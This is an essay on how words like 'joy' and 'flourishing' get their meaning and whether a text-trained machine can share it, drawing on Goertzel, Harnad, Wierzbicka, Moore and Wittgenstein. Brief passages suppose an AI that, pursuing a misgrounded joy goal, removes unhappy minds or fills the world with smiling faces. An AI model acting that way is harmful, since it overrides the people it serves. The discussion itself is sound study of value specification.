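# How words such as joy and flourishing get their meaning, and whether a machine trained on text or behaviour can share it

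## What does it mean to ground a word like joy in feeling?

People who propose values for artificial intelligence usually state them in ordinary words, saying that a machine should promote wellbeing, human flourishing, or joy. People use these words easily, but it is hard to say what gives them their meaning. One old and natural answer is that a person knows what "joy" means because she has felt it. If so, a machine that feels nothing may lack part of the word's meaning even when it uses the word correctly.

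In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) made joy part of a proposal for what advanced AI should value. He asked which values should guide the universe after technology has changed the nature of life and mind, and first considered maximizing the total happiness in the cosmos. He thought that even with a perfect definition of happiness, this could end in one endless wave of pleasure with no minds or lives left in it, so he added growth. Happiness and growth together would still permit an AI to remove unhappy minds painlessly and replace them with better ones, so he also added choice. He called the result the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice". The three can conflict, so anyone who applies the principle has to weight them against each other.

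Goertzel defines growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This is loose, but a mathematician could probably make it precise. For choice, he refers the reader to a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He gives no settled definition of happiness, and admits that this is a serious problem. He leaves it for later by making the goal to find out what happiness is and then maximize it.

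Goertzel briefly tries defining happiness as the state of a mind that gets to determine enough of its destiny by free choice. This fits badly with the rest of his essay, where he wants minds to be free to choose unhappiness and worries about minds that freely shut themselves up in video games and stay unhappy forever. Under this definition, those minds would seem to be happy.

An earlier essay on the morality of future AI, Goertzel (2002), helps to explain why growth got a definition and happiness did not. It sorts values into "Easy" and "Hard". The creation of new patterns is Easy because a programmer can give the machine a mathematical way to recognize it. Happiness is Hard because a young AI has no concept of it, and Goertzel thought the concept too subtle to write into code. The machine would have to learn it from experience, and he feared that by the time it did, its mind might be too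 complex for anyone to adjust.

### Two ways to give a machine the value

The 2004 essay describes two methods, which Goertzel meant to combine. In the first, instruction, the designers write what they can of the principle into the program and then raise the system rather like a child, by interacting with it, setting it an example and scolding it when it behaves badly. They also inspect its "brain" and modify it as they go. Goertzel adds that nobody can teach a baby mind from abstract principles alone, so the teachers must start from a specific ethical system that agrees with the principle.

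The second method is to build the value into the way the machine thinks. Goertzel's example is Novamente, an AI design he and his collaborators were then developing, in which many semi-independent processes work on a shared store of knowledge. The process that forms new concepts would be rewarded for concepts that contain a lot of new pattern, which serves growth, and for concepts that tend to produce good feeling when the system thinks about them. The part of the system that draws inferences could similarly be steered towards conclusions that are surprising and that it expects to go along with its own happiness.

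The affect in question is the machine's own. In the 2002 essay, Goertzel described a software object, the PleasureNode, as a loose equivalent of the signals that feed pleasure into a human brain. The program's simplest goal is to raise the node's "satisfaction". The system's happiness is distinct from this satisfaction and consists of a complicated pattern of activity across the whole program, which often involves the node. None of this shows that anything in the program feels good, because a number can go up without anyone feeling pleasure.

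Goertzel recognized a second gap, between the state that the program rewards and what people call joy. He proposed that teachers raise the machine's pleasure whenever it was with happy people, so that it would come to value their happiness. For this to work, the machine would need good cameras and microphones, or some other way to pick up emotional cues, and Novamente did not yet have one. Without one, he warned, a system might reach superhuman intelligence and never learn to tell whether a human being was happy.

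### What Goertzel changed later

In *Joy and Pain* (2009), part of a manifesto he published online, Goertzel first describes joy as an experience that nobody can analyse, then offers an account of the pattern behind it, writing, "Joy is the feeling of increasing unity." The idea comes from a psychologist named Paulhan, who had described happiness as a feeling of increasing order about a century earlier. Goertzel tested the definition on a hard case, the high from crack cocaine. He concluded that the drug gives a brief rush of unity by putting important parts of the mind to sleep, whereas some natural joys bring all of the mind and body together.

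He also noticed that the pattern and the feeling can occur separately. People with certain neurological disorders recognize a sensation as pain, yet it does not hurt. In some kinds of depression, as he describes them, a person judges that things are good but does not enjoy them. These cases raise doubts about the definition, or at least about using it alone. The definition also still contains the word "feeling", so someone who had never felt anything could learn to measure unity in a mind but would not understand the rest of it.

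A companion piece, *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009), keeps the analysis and bases a value on it, that there should be minds that can experience the joy of coming together with each other and with their surroundings. *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (2011) drops the analysis. In it, Goertzel redefines growth and choice as a matching pair. Growth is the change from present possibility into future actuality, as when a seed becomes a plant, and choice is the change from future possibility into present actuality, as when one of many possible plants becomes the real one. About joy he writes, "Joy just is", and he compares it to the Buddhist notion of suchness, something more directly real in experience than any object.

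So "joy" was less clearly defined than it had been in 2009, even though more now depended on the word. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) used "Joy, Growth and Freedom" to clarify another vague term, "Friendly AI", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had introduced for advanced systems that act with human benefit in mind. "Friendly" is therefore explained partly by "joy", and the 2011 post explains "joy" by referring readers to their own experience. That is probably good enough for most human readers, but a machine may have no such experience to consult.

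### Feeling, and the grounding of words

Psychologists use *affect* for feeling in the broad sense, including moods, emotions, pleasure and displeasure. The *valence* of a feeling is how pleasant or unpleasant it is; relief has positive valence and dread has negative valence. Its *arousal* is how activated or calm it is. Contentment and elation are both pleasant, but elation has much higher arousal. Researchers also apply both terms to words, based on people's ratings, so "holiday" has a more positive valence than "funeral", and "explosion" has higher arousal than "pillow".

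*Interoception* is sensing the inside of one's own body, as when someone feels hungry or notices their heart pounding before an exam. Descriptions of joy often include such sensations, like lightness or warmth in the chest, but these may not be all there is to joy.

An *evaluative word* is one that people normally use to call something good or bad. For example, calling a joke "cruel" criticizes it, while calling it "long" may only describe its length. "Joyous" and "flourishing" are evaluative too.

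*Symbol grounding* is the connection of a word to something other than more words. A child who has stroked a cat has such a connection for the word "cat". Someone who knows no Hungarian and has only a Hungarian dictionary written in Hungarian has none for the words in it, because every entry leads only to other entries. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, complained that guidelines for safe AI left their value words ungrounded in this way. The word "cat" can be grounded in an animal that anyone can see and touch. An obvious candidate for grounding "joy" is the feeling, and the *affective grounding* hypothesis holds that a word's meaning rests at least partly on affect that the speaker has felt. The qualification "at least partly" allows that a person who has known little joy may still understand most of what others mean by the word.

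In 2004, Goertzel expected joy, growth and choice to start out "grounded in human concepts and feelings" and to gain other, related groundings as minds changed. He also hoped that a principle based on these abstract concepts would survive while an AI repeatedly rewrote itself, whereas a concrete rule, such as one against killing humans, would not. These expectations conflict if the grounding of "joy" shifts far enough, because the principle could then survive word for word and direct the machine towards something no human would recognize as joy. The relation between the old and new groundings is supposed to prevent this, but Goertzel does not say how close it must be.

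### Where the meaning could come from

Feeling is one of three candidate sources of the meaning of "joy". On this view, a person has felt joy, has learned to call it "joy", and understands other people's joy by its likeness to her own. This explains why a reader can find "Joy just is" a perfectly good answer. The difficulty is that nobody can directly compare two people's feelings to check that they match.

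On one view, the meaning of a word like "joy" consists in a shared social practice, in which a community teaches its members when to apply the word and corrects their mistakes. Strangers can then agree about joy without comparing their private feelings. But this account may leave out the feeling itself, which is what people take themselves to be talking about.

The remaining candidate is verbal definition, such as "the feeling of increasing unity." A definition is available to anyone who can read, presumably including a machine, but the reader must already understand its words.

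A word can draw on all of these sources at once. A small girl runs into the sea, shrieking, and her father remarks on how joyful she is; years later she reads that joy goes deeper than fun and adjusts how she uses the word. Goertzel's training scheme also combines sources. The teachers know from social use which people to call happy, and the PleasureNode stands in for felt affect. The proportions probably vary from word to word. "Flourishing" seems to depend less on any one feeling than "joy" does, since flourishing is hardly something a person feels suddenly. If the sources do combine, it is useful to ask how much of a word's meaning a speaker who lacks one of them can get from the others.

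### What it is to share a meaning

A woman has worked behind a bar for twenty years but has never had an alcoholic drink. Does she mean the same thing by "drunk" as her customers do?

She plainly does in one respect, which is *same use*. She applies the word to the same people as they do, and more carefully, since she has to decide whom to stop serving.

She also uses "drunk" to refer to the same condition as other speakers do, the one that alcohol causes in people. This is *same reference*, and it can hold even when someone misapplies the word. Suppose she thinks a diabetic customer with low blood sugar is drunk. She is mistaken because she, like other speakers, uses the word to refer to drunkenness and not to slurred speech. The opposite case is a new barman who thinks "drunk" means slurring and swaying. He will agree with everyone else on most nights, but he will misjudge a customer who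 is drunk without showing those signs, and he won't see why anyone corrects him.

The woman has never felt drunk, so she lacks *acquaintance* with drunkenness. Philosophers took the term from Bertrand Russell, who wrote in *The Problems of Philosophy* that people have acquaintance with "anything of which we are directly aware" (quoted in *Knowledge of Things*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* characterizes the opposite, knowledge by description, as indirect and inferential, and notes a dispute over whether any specially privileged knowledge by acquaintance exists. The barwoman knows drunkenness in great detail, but only by description. Acquaintance without the description is also possible, or nearly so. A boy who has drunk spiked punch at a party feels exactly what drunkenness is like, but may tell his friends that he is coming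 down with flu. Russell held that acquaintance with a thing is logically independent of knowing any truths about it, but thought it rash to assume that people ever have acquaintance without also knowing some truth about the thing.

Drunkenness has a known cause, and a breath test can settle many of the doubtful cases. Joy has many causes and no comparable test, so when one of two speakers has never felt joy, it is much harder to establish that they use the word to refer to the same thing.

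### Why this matters for a machine's goals

Suppose the designers of a powerful AI give it the goal of increasing joy. In familiar situations, they may only need it to use the word "joy" as people do. It would call weddings joyful but not bereavements, and act accordingly.

A system that tries to produce as much joy as possible, however, will go beyond familiar cases like weddings to new drugs, altered brains and perhaps new kinds of mind, for which people have no settled habit of using the word. What the system does in those cases depends on what its word "joy" refers to. If, like the barman, it has attached the word to the outward signs, it could fill the world with smiling faces and be correct by its own definition. Goertzel's wave of pleasure and his crack smoker are also unsettled cases, and he had to stop and think about both.

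His instruction to find out what happiness is raises the same problem at an earlier point, because an inquirer must first pick out the thing to be studied. Chemists could discover what water is because they already had samples to check their theories against. People who study happiness can check theirs against their own happy moments. A machine without feelings would have to rely on what people say and do. If its word "happiness" referred to the wrong thing from the start, it might do the research without error and still produce a theory that was correct about that thing rather than about happiness.

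Whether the machine needs acquaintance depends on what the designers want from it. Goertzel's principle covers happiness anywhere in the universe, so a joyful machine would be part of the aim. Someone who only wants an AI to look after human joy could do without acquaintance, provided a system that has never felt joy can still have same reference. The designers also have to decide what to test. Asking the machine to pick out the joyful entries in diaries measures same use, but even a perfect score would not show what "joy" picks out for the machine in a case that no diarist has described.

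## Can definitions alone say what joy or flourishing is?

Verbal definitions are the easiest of the three candidate sources of meaning to give to a machine, because they are text, but they may not be enough. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. As with the Hungarian dictionary, the learner goes from entry to entry without end. Harnad thought this task was difficult but possible. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar position, but they already had a language and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He thought the task would be impossible for a learner who had no first language, and he argued that a computer program that only manipulates symbols by their shapes is in the same position.

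Harnad proposed connecting some words directly to the things they name. A child who can recognize horses and stripes by sight can learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify the first zebra she sees. "Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". For Harnad, "horse" is grounded in an ability to tell horses from everything else by their sensory features. He conceded that even a system with all such abilities would offer "no guarantee that our model has captured subjective meaning", which matters a great deal for "joy", though hardly at all for "horse".

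### A dictionary of seven words

Here is a very small dictionary in which joy, happiness and pleasure define one another.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| joy | great happiness |
| happiness | great pleasure |
| pleasure | small joy |
| great | not small |
| small | not great |
| bliss | great joy |
| contentment | small happiness |

Suppose a reader knows the word "great" but not "joy", "happiness", "pleasure" or "small". She looks up "joy" and finds that it is great happiness. Happiness is defined as great pleasure, and pleasure as small joy, which brings her back to the word she started with. She can work out what "small" means, and that joy is greater than happiness and happiness greater than pleasure, but not what there is more of. The definitions would work just as well if "mountain", "hill" and "mound" replaced "joy", "happiness" and "pleasure" throughout, so she cannot tell whether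 they describe feelings or landscape.

If she also knows "pleasure", she can learn "happiness", then "joy", and then the other two. She could equally well start with "joy" or "happiness". She therefore needs two words from elsewhere, either "great" or "small" and one of the three feeling words, which makes six possible choices. She can't do without a feeling word, because each of the three is defined using another of the three.

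### Real dictionaries as graphs

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, did this exercise on four English dictionaries. They turned each one into a graph, with an arrow from every word in a definition to the word it defines. They left out grammatical words such as "if" and "his", ignored word order, and kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech.

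To find the *kernel*, they removed every word that appears in no definition, then every word that appeared only in the definitions of the removed words, and so on until they could remove no more. In the toy dictionary, this removes "bliss" and "contentment" and leaves the other five words. Each dictionary has exactly one kernel, and a reader who knows every word in it can learn the remaining words by looking them up.

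Next they divided the kernel into groups. Within each group, a chain of definitions leads from any word to any other. The *core* is the part whose definitions use no words from outside it. In the toy dictionary, the core is "great" and "small". The feeling words depend on those two, so the researchers call them a satellite. The core of a real dictionary is essentially one very large group, with many small satellites around it.

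The *minimal grounding set*, or MinSet, is the smallest set of words that a reader must already know in order to learn all the others from definitions. It has to include at least one word from every circle of definitions, because a reader who knows none of the words in a circle can't learn any of them from their definitions. If she knows at least one in each, there is always an unknown word whose definition she can already read, so she can learn the rest one at a time. No known method finds the smallest such set quickly for every large graph. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used an optimization program, adding circles as constraints when needed. They found exact answers for the two smaller dictionaries and, after several days of computing, nearly minimal sets for the two larger ones.

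| Dictionary | Words (first meanings) | Kernel | Core | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 1,094 |

So someone who knew the right 373 words could, in principle, learn the rest of the Cambridge dictionary from its definitions alone. A great many sets of 373 words would work, just as six pairs did in the toy example.

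Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues report averages for each layer but do not list the words, so their paper doesn't show whether these sets contain words for feelings and values. People learn core words younger and use them more often than the rest of the dictionary, so "good" and "happy" are probably in the core, but this is a guess. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2009) gives a toy dictionary in which "good" means "not bad" and "bad" means "not good", so every MinSet has to include one of the two. Even "apple" depends on them, because an apple is a red fruit, a fruit is something edible, and "edible" means "good". But the example is contrived. In a real dictionary, the circles that run through "good" might all pass through some more neutral word, such as "want" or "use", and a MinSet could then break them without containing any evaluative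 word.

Even that would not show that a reader can learn what "good" means without knowing any evaluative word beforehand. The method counts a word as learnable once the reader knows every word in its definition, however poor the definition is. If a dictionary defines "glee" as "great delight", for example, the method counts it as learnable from "great" and "delight". Yet Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues use "glee" as an example of a word that people must learn from direct experience. In discussing "Schadenfreude", which means glee at another's misfortune, they say they think a person could learn "misfortune" from a definition but not "glee". More generally, they make an exception for new sensations, on the assumption that words cannot convey them to someone who has not had them. That assumption may well be right, but it does not come from the graphs, which show that surprisingly few words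 need to come from outside the dictionary.

*Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that the kernel is more abstract than the rest of the dictionary once one allows for the age at which people learn the words. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) returned to the problem with eight dictionaries in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*. To avoid relying on the first definition of each word, they had a program translate the definitions into graphs of concepts, which separates some of a word's senses. As they reduced these graphs, the remaining concepts were more abstract and learned at a younger age. Graphs made in the old way showed no clear trend, and the new method had to discard many definitions, so the result is tentative. If it holds, the starting vocabulary includes abstract words as well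 as words for things a parent can point to, such as bananas.

### Wierzbicka's explications

A lexicographer can also break the circles by leaving a few chosen words undefined. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has worked on a list of such words since the early 1970s, later with Cliff Goddard. It now has about 65 *semantic primes*, meanings that they believe every language can express and nobody can explain in simpler terms. They explain other words in short scripts, called explications, that use only the primes.

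In *Emotions across Languages and Cultures* (1999), Wierzbicka explains joy as a feeling that goes with certain thoughts. A joyful person thinks that "something very good is happening" and that she wants it to be happening, and she feels something very good, as people do when they think this. A happy person thinks that some good things have happened to her, that she wanted such things to happen, and that she doesn't want anything else now. She feels something good because of these thoughts, but not something "very good".

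These scripts are more informative than "great happiness". In them, joy is the stronger feeling and can be about something that is not happening to the person who feels it, as when a woman sees her sister come safely out of surgery. They also suggest why someone can be quite happy with a dentist's appointment on Tuesday but not joyful about it. This would help a learner of English who had been treating the two words as synonyms.

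But FEEL, GOOD and BAD are primes, so the scheme does not define them. FEEL was on Wierzbicka's first list of fourteen in 1972, and she added GOOD and BAD later. Nearly everything that makes "joy" a word for a pleasant feeling depends on FEEL and GOOD. Replacing GOOD with BAD in the script, and having the person not want what is happening, gives something like distress. Removing FEEL leaves a favourable opinion of events. Wierzbicka accepts that the primes are left undefined because she believes that they are innate and that every human reader therefore already has them. A text-only system may not start with them.

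One objection to the scheme is that the primes may not be universal. Some anthropologists have described languages that seem to have no general word for feeling, and in others the nearest word also covers something else, as the Malay *rasa* covers taste. Defenders reply that such a word has two meanings, one of which is exactly FEEL. This is plausible for some words, but if an analyst can find a second meaning whenever a word doesn't fit, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

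Another objection is that the scripts do not fit their words closely enough. A man watching his daughter receive a medal may think and feel everything in the script for joy, yet call the feeling pride. A woman may wake up joyful with nothing particular in mind. Wierzbicka can partly answer the second case, because her script requires only that the woman feel something *like* what people typically feel when they think that something very good is happening. But this answer helps only readers who know what that feeling is like.

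### Two definitions of flourishing

People who want to measure flourishing, or build machines to promote it, can stipulate a definition. In *On the Promotion of Human Flourishing* (2017), the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close social relationships. He added financial and material stability as a means of sustaining these five.

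Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Taboo Your Words* offers a good way to test such a definition. In his example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it does not. If neither may use the word "sound", Albert has to talk about acoustic vibrations and Barry about auditory experiences, and they find that they do not disagree. One can try the same with "flourishing", also forbidding "good", "well", "worthwhile" and other words that could stand in for it.

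People answering the questionnaire for VanderWeele's domains rate how happy they usually feel and how satisfied they are with life as a whole. The first rating depends on what the respondent means by "happy". For the second, she has to judge whether her life is good enough. For meaning and purpose, she rates how far the things she does are *worthwhile*, which is an evaluative word. She also rates whether she understands her purpose in life, but she could understand it even if her purpose were to swindle people. For character, she says whether she acts to promote *good*, even in difficult situations, and whether she can give up some *happiness* now for more later. For relationships, she says whether she is *content* with them and whether they are as satisfying as she would want.

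Health seems easier to define neutrally. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defined it without evaluative words, roughly as having organs that do what is statistically normal for the species in aid of survival and reproduction. By this definition, a couple who have themselves sterilized because they want no more children are less healthy, but they are not obviously flourishing any less. To decide whether they are, we have to ask whether the lost function was good for them. Financial stability is the most neutral item of all, and VanderWeele includes it as a means to the others.

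VanderWeele also defines flourishing in one sentence, as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. This definition openly relies on the word "good". That is not a serious problem for a survey, because the respondents already understand "good" and "happy". A machine given only the survey's list could add up the scores, but it would depend on the respondents for what the scores are about.

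*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build AI to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm. It cites VanderWeele's domains and favours a broad definition, but it also describes attempts in neuroscience to define flourishing as a set of brain states and dynamics that support "meaning-making and adaptive integration". This wording relies on value judgements, though it may look purely descriptive. A man who sees secret messages in car number plates is making meaning all day, so only a good sort of meaning-making can count. "Adaptive" means suited to some end, and someone has to say which end. A woman living with a violent husband may adapt by becoming quiet and watchful, which keeps her safe but is hardly flourishing. "Integration" is the most descriptive of these terms, and recalls Goertzel's "increasing unity", but it leaves unexplained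 why a more integrated brain should belong to a better life.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let individual users and communities decide what flourishing is for them. This is a sensible way to deal with disagreement, and it protects people from a machine that imposes its makers' ideals. But if a user asks for help to live well, the request doesn't specify what flourishing is for them, because "live well" is another evaluative term.

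### Moore's open question

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" cannot be defined without using other evaluative words. Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "what we desire to desire". A person can agree that we desire to desire something and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the two expressions had the same meaning, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the question stays open for any definition, and concluded that goodness is simple and indefinable. He compared it to yellow. Physicists can say which vibrations of light correspond to yellow, but those vibrations are not what people mean by the word.

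We can try the same test on the brain definition of flourishing. If a neurologist reports that a patient's brain has all the required states, her brother can still reasonably ask whether her life is going well. The test also seems to work for "joy". A man's mind may be more unified than it was last week, and his wife may still wonder whether he is joyful.

A common reply is that a true definition need not be obvious. Before modern chemistry, a person could understand the word "water" and still doubt that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it was. Goodness might similarly turn out to be some natural property that nobody has yet identified. Even a definition that only states what people mean by a word may surprise them. English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", but few can state the rule, and some might doubt it when a linguist tells them. William Frankena,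 in a 1939 paper on what Moore had called the naturalistic fallacy, added that Moore assumed what he had to prove, because someone who accepts a definition of "good" will not agree that it is still an open question whether whatever fits the definition is good.

The reply is good. Moore's argument shows why a true definition of "good" or "joy" would be hard to recognize, but not that none exists. Someone who claimed to have found the brain pattern that constitutes joy would have to check it against people whom everyone already counted as joyful, as the chemists did with their samples of water.

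Once the checking was finished, someone who could not have done it could still use the result. A chemist who had never seen or drunk water could find it with the formula and the right instruments. Nobody currently knows the equivalent pattern for joy, but if it were known and correct, a machine with a brain scanner could use the word "joy" to refer to what we refer to, without ever having felt anything.

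### What a reader can get from a definition

In a later post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad points out that the words of a definition need to be grounded for the learner but not for the source. A printed dictionary has no grounding, yet people learn from it. By the same reasoning, he thinks a language model could explain a word to a person even if the model's own words are ungrounded, as he believes they are.

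A definition can teach a reader a lot if she already understands the words in it. A teenager who knows "glee" and "misfortune" can quickly learn that "Schadenfreude" means glee at another person's misfortune, and may realize that she has felt it. She can also use a definition to distinguish two feelings that she had always called by one name.

The outcome is less clear when the reader has had only a related feeling. A man who has often been contented but has never felt joy can gather from Wierzbicka's script that joy is also a good feeling, that it is stronger, and that it usually comes when something very good is happening. If joy is a stronger version of contentment, he may now have a fair idea of it. If it is a different kind of feeling, he will probably wrongly imagine intense contentment, and further definitions are unlikely to correct him.

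"Flourishing" is easier for him because he understands "good". He can read VanderWeele's list as a proposal about which things make a life good, and argue that it should include beauty or leave out money. A reader who had no evaluative words could learn to score a life against the list, but would not know why anyone should want a high score.

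## How does a community teach a word for a private feeling?

A mother can teach her son the word "dog" by pointing at a dog and saying the word. If he later calls a sheep a dog, she can correct him, because they can both see the sheep. "Joy" is harder to teach because she can point at his grin, or at the new bicycle that caused it, but not at the feeling. She also has no direct way to check that he has attached the word to the right feeling. Yet Nencheva, Tamir and Lew-Williams report in *Caregiver speech predicts the emergence of children's emotion vocabulary* (2023) that at least half of the toddlers in their data could say "happy" and "sad" by the age of two and a half, according to their parents.

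Definitions are little help to a child who knows few words. Another answer is that the child learns a word from what people around him do and say when they use it. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known argument for this kind of answer in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

### Wittgenstein's argument

In §244, Wittgenstein asks how words come to refer to sensations, and offers one possibility. A child hurts himself and cries. Adults talk to him and teach him to say "ow", and later "my knee hurts". The words give him a new way to behave when he is in pain, and they partly replace crying rather than describe it. The adults can teach him this without inspecting the pain, because they can see the fall, the tears and the grazed knee. Later he can say that his tooth hurts without crying, and people will usually believe him.

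Joy has natural expressions too. A small child laughs, claps or runs in circles, and adults supply "hooray" and then "you're happy!" But these signs are less dependable than a scream of pain. Nencheva and colleagues point out that tears can signal joy or grief, and that a visitor's arrival may bring excitement or dread. Joy can also come from events as different as a favourite player's goal and a cartoon villain slipping on a banana peel. An adult who teaches the word therefore has to consider the situation as well as the child's face.

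Wittgenstein next asks what would happen if people showed no outward signs of pain (§257). Nobody could then teach a child the word "toothache", but perhaps a clever child could invent a name for the sensation. This name would be a word in a private language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the words of such a language refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so nobody else can understand it. An older edition of that article excludes personal codes, because someone could in principle decipher them, as scholars did with Samuel Pepys's shorthand diary.

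In §258, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a sensation of this kind. Tully (2014), in *Ludwig Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, retells the case with a man stranded on a desert island who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. Because he cannot define "S" in other words, he concentrates on the sensation, as if pointing at it in his mind, and tries to fix its connection with "S" so that he will use the sign correctly from then on.

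On Thursday he feels something and wonders whether it is S again. He can compare it only with his memory of the earlier sensation, and what he remembers as S is whatever now strikes him as S, so if the feeling seems to be S, he can't find out that it isn't. Wittgenstein thinks that nothing here would make an answer wrong, so the problem is not that the man may have a bad memory, which would give wrong answers. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right," he writes, and he concludes that it makes no sense to talk about "right" in this case. The man has a habit of writing the mark, but the mark has no meaning. Searching his memory again would not help. In §265, Wittgenstein compares this kind of checking to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

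In §293 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it, which they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at his own. The boxes might all contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. If people still had a use for the word "beetle", Wittgenstein says, it would not name the thing in the box, and what was in the box would make no difference to how they used the word.

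### What happens to the feeling?

Scholars still dispute what Wittgenstein's beetle example shows, furiously so according to the New Statesman (2024). Wittgenstein argues against one account of feeling words, in which each person names an inner object that only he can inspect. If this account were true, he argues, the object would make no difference to how people used the word. He does not conclude that people feel nothing. In §304 he calls a sensation "not a something, but not a nothing either", which is a vague description but not a denial of pain.

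The argument is convincing if it claims only that a person cannot give "joy" its ordinary meaning just by attending to a feeling and deciding to call it that. Goertzel writes that joy just is, and leaves his readers to consult their own experience. They know which experience to consult because other people have taught them the word.

The feeling may still contribute to the meaning of "joy". The diary example suggests that nobody could make up the word in private, but it leaves open whether people who have learned the word and felt joy understand a part of its meaning that a speaker who has never felt it would miss.

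Some philosophers hold that a feeling word refers to the feeling itself, and that a person could name a feeling without outside help. A. J. Ayer (1954), in *Can There Be a Private Language?*, argued that checking has to stop somewhere. A man stranded on an island might have a neighbour to correct him when he named a sensation, but he would still have to recognize the sounds she made, and he could not go on checking that recognition forever. Ayer saw no reason why the man could rely on recognition for her words but not for his own sensation.

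A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that public checks may conflict with one another, so people have some chance of discovering a mistake. This is a real difference, but perhaps only one of degree, because the man might notice that S always comes an hour before a migraine. If he writes "S" one morning and no migraine follows, he has some reason to doubt his entry.

Wittgenstein considers a similar case in §270. The diarist finds that whenever he writes "S", a manometer shows that his blood pressure has risen, so he can now report the rise without the instrument. According to the encyclopedia article *Private language argument*, "S" has acquired a public use, roughly "blood pressure rising", and the private object drops out of its meaning. But the diarist must somehow detect the rise, presumably by interoception. If he stopped feeling anything, he would probably need the manometer again.

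Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, concludes that the diary argument cannot be cogent, and thinks that languages that are private only by accident count against it. Suppose a man writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation, which has no outward sign but could be detected by a brain scanner nobody has yet built. His "S" is not strictly private, because someone could one day learn what it refers to. But when he writes it, he has no more to go on than Wittgenstein's diarist, so it would be odd if only one of them could mean something by "S".

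The beetle example has its own weaknesses. The dictionary entry *Beetle in the Box* notes that, as Wittgenstein sets up the case, the beetles are either the same or different, whether or not anyone can say which. A believer in private feelings can accept that. The beetles also have no effect on anyone, whereas joy makes people laugh and sing. If the thing in the box regularly made its owner laugh and sing, other people could use "beetle" for whatever had these effects.

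The meaning of "joy" may depend on both social practice and private feeling. A community teaches the word through joy's usual expressions and occasions, and the word then refers to the feeling that usually accompanies them. Two people's feelings can differ somewhat, but they must be similar enough for both people to learn the word from the same lessons.

### What caregivers say around "happy"

Nencheva and colleagues searched 2,936 transcripts of conversations with toddlers between 16 and 30 months old, which contain over a million remarks by caregivers. They looked for eight words: "happy", "love", "hate", "hurt", "mad", "sad", "scared" and "tired". Each time one of these words appeared, a program estimated how positive or negative the ten remarks before it and the ten after it were.

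The caregivers' talk became more positive as they approached a word like "happy" and more negative as they approached a word like "sad". They also tended to use words with similar positive or negative associations in the same sentence. One caregiver said, "Somebody must have given him a kiss there because he's happy now." A child who knows "kiss" could guess from this that being happy is nice. The pattern also held in a preregistered analysis of a longer list of 94 words for mental states.

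Some evidence suggests that children use these clues. In vocabulary reports on 5,520 toddlers, a child was more likely to say an emotion word if she already said other words that were similarly positive or negative. Children also started saying emotion words earlier when those were the words caregivers most consistently surrounded with matching talk, though this comparison covers only seven words.

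The researchers then followed 35 children over time. If a caregiver surrounded emotion words with matching talk in the earlier recordings, the child tended to do the same in the later ones. The children's earlier speech did not predict what the caregivers did later, which makes it less likely that the adults were simply following the children. The result was weaker when the researchers looked only at the sentence containing the emotion word, and it disappeared when they also used a longer list of words.

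All of this is correlational, and a cheerful, talkative family might pass on its habits in other ways. The Society for Research in Child Development's summary *What a wonderful day, I'm so happy!* (2023) calls for direct research on cause and effect, and warns that parents' reports of vocabulary are less robust than measures taken from the children.

If the clues do help, children can learn emotion words in a way that is missing from Wittgenstein's example. The boy with the grazed knee learns "hurt" while he is hurting. A girl who is bored may hear her father call a man in a picture book happy, and still learn something about the word from the rest of what he says. But she must already know that some of his other words, such as "kiss", go with pleasant things.

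The child's own feelings may also matter. In *Dynamic Interaction of Affect and Language in Children's Home Environments* (2025), Nencheva, Van Dusen and colleagues studied 25 families with toddlers between 24 and 30 months old. Each child wore a recorder for two days, and every 45 minutes a caregiver rated the valence (pleasantness) and arousal (energy) of the child's feelings and her own. Toddlers were more likely to know words they often heard at pleasant or high-energy moments.

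The results suggest that good moods are good times for learning words, but not that the moods become part of what the words mean. The study covered all sorts of words, and caregivers and children also talked more during good moods, which may be why the children knew the words. The researchers measured which words the toddlers knew at the time but did not observe them learning those words, and they relied on caregivers to judge how the toddlers felt.

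### Does feeling help children learn abstract words?

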